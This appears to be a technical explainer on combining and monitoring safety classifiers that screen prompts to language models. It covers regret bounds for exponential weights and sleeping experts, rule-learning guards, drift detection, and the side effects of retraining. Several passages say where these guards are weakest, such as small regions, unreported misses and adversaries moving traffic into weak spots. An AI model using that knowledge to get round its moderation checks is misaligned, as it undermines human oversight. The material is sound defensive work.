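The algorithm is appealing because its guarantee holds for any sequence of prompts, even one chosen by an adversary. Its regret, meaning its expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best single classifier, is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$ after $T$ prompts with $K$ classifiers. For three classifiers and 10,000 prompts, this bound is about 105 extra mistakes, ignoring constants, or about 1% of the prompts.

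But the guarantee is only that the combination will approach the accuracy of the best single classifier, which may still make many avoidable mistakes. In the role-play and source-code example at the start, the best single classifier, A, made 185 mistakes on 2,000 prompts, while using the better classifier in each region reduced that to 101.

It also requires labels for live traffic, and every classifier has to run on every labelled prompt. If the system learns only how the chosen classifier did, the bound grows to order $\sqrt{KT}$, according to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025). Ghosh and colleagues proposed short phases of learning from a compliance team's labels, followed by much longer phases in which only the best classifier runs. In their test, the system approached the performance of the best classifier, but GPT-4 supplied the labels, so a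 classifier that shared GPT-4's mistakes would have had an advantage.

Exponential weights can adapt slowly, because a classifier that did badly for months still has a very low weight even if it is now the best. *PB-OEL* (2025), a general method for real-time safety assessment, deals with this by resetting all the weights at regular intervals.

### A guarantee for each region

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, show how to bound regret in every region at once, even if the regions overlap. They make a copy of each classifier for each region, and the copy "sleeps" on prompts from outside its region. The regret in region $g$ is then of order $\sqrt{T_g\log N}$, where $T_g$ is the number of prompts from the region and $N$ is the total number of originals and copies.

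With five classifiers and four regions, $N$ is 25. Out of 10,000 prompts, a region with 6,000 would have a regret of about 139, or 2% of its prompts, while one with 300 would have a regret of about 31, or 10%. The guarantee is again weakest for small regions.

The guarantee is weaker still if people review only flagged prompts, because this reveals false alarms but never misses. Blum and Lykouris get around this by requesting labels at random times. One version of their method has a regret bound that is larger by a factor of $T^{1/6}$. For the region with 300 prompts, that raises the bound to about 144, nearly half the number of prompts, so it is close to useless there.

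They also prove that no such guarantee is possible in general if the goal in each region is to minimise the simple average of its miss rate and false positive rate. Minimising this average means flagging a text when its chance of being harmful exceeds the region's base rate, so overlapping regions can require different decisions on the same text. For example, suppose 10% of role-play and 50% of prompts in the low-resource language are harmful. A role-play in that language with a 30% chance of being harmful should then be flagged to minimise the average for role-play, but not to minimise the average for the language. Counting all mistakes equally avoids this conflict.

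### From reweighting to rules

*LiSA*, from Google (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), learns in use without changing its single guard. It turns users' reports of the guard's mistakes into written rules, which the guard reads when a similar case comes up. Each broad rule is scored by a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the lower end of a range that narrows as evidence accumulates. With a 5% cutoff, for example, a rule with one supporting report and no contradictions scores 0.22, while one with 20 supporting reports scores 0.87. If no rule qualifies, the guard decides as before.

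This is the same idea as partial pooling, that a few reports from one region should change little. The cautious score matters most when the reports are unreliable. With 20% of the reported labels wrong, the average F1 on three benchmarks was 0.917 with the cautious score, 0.883 with the rule's plain accuracy and 0.854 with no check. The unadapted guard scored 0.818. However, every mistake the guard made was reported in the simulation, while real users rarely report a harmful request that got through, especially one of their own.

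### Monitoring and updating

Once the combination is live, the operator can track each region's share of traffic, its flag rate, how often the classifiers disagree and how many prompts are unfamiliar, all without labels. People looking for gaps will tend to shift their traffic towards the regions where the combination is weakest, so a growing region deserves attention even if its flag rate is steady. Tracking many measures risks too many false alarms, though. Twenty independent daily measures, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.27% (the usual three-standard-deviation rule), will produce a false alarm about every 19 days.

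A measure of how much the text has changed overall can miss a change that matters. Xin and colleagues compared earlier and later comments from a public discussion platform. Their overall measure was 0.08, well below its alarm level of 0.30, even though the share of comments attacking someone's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points and toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. But the alarm level may have been too high, since the overall measure reached only 0.28 when they switched to an entirely different dataset on which missed toxic texts rose by 13 points. Three other measures did raise an alarm on the comments, two tracking identity attacks and one tracking missed toxic comments, but all three needed labels. An operator therefore still has to label a small random sample of live traffic, including prompts that nothing flagged.

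After detecting a change, the operator should try resetting the threshold before refitting anything. Xin and colleagues retrained their classifier on 800 examples, most of them likely mistakes, and recall on the new dataset rose from 71% to 85%. But they also reset the threshold on new data to target 85% recall, and they compared the result with the old classifier at its original threshold. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose too, from about 63% to 71%, so much of the improvement may have come from flagging more inputs overall. They could have tested this by resetting the old classifier's threshold as well.

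Fixing one weakness in a classifier can create others. Tehabsim and colleagues took a detector that compares prompts with a reference set and swapped in examples of an attack it was missing. On one language model, its recall for that attack rose from 1% to 100%, but its average recall for eleven other kinds of attack fell from 56% to between 42% and 49%. On another model, recall fell even for the target attack, and average recall for the others fell from 47% to 14% or less. An operator who adds labels or a new classifier to help one region should therefore repeat the comparison in every region before releasing the update.
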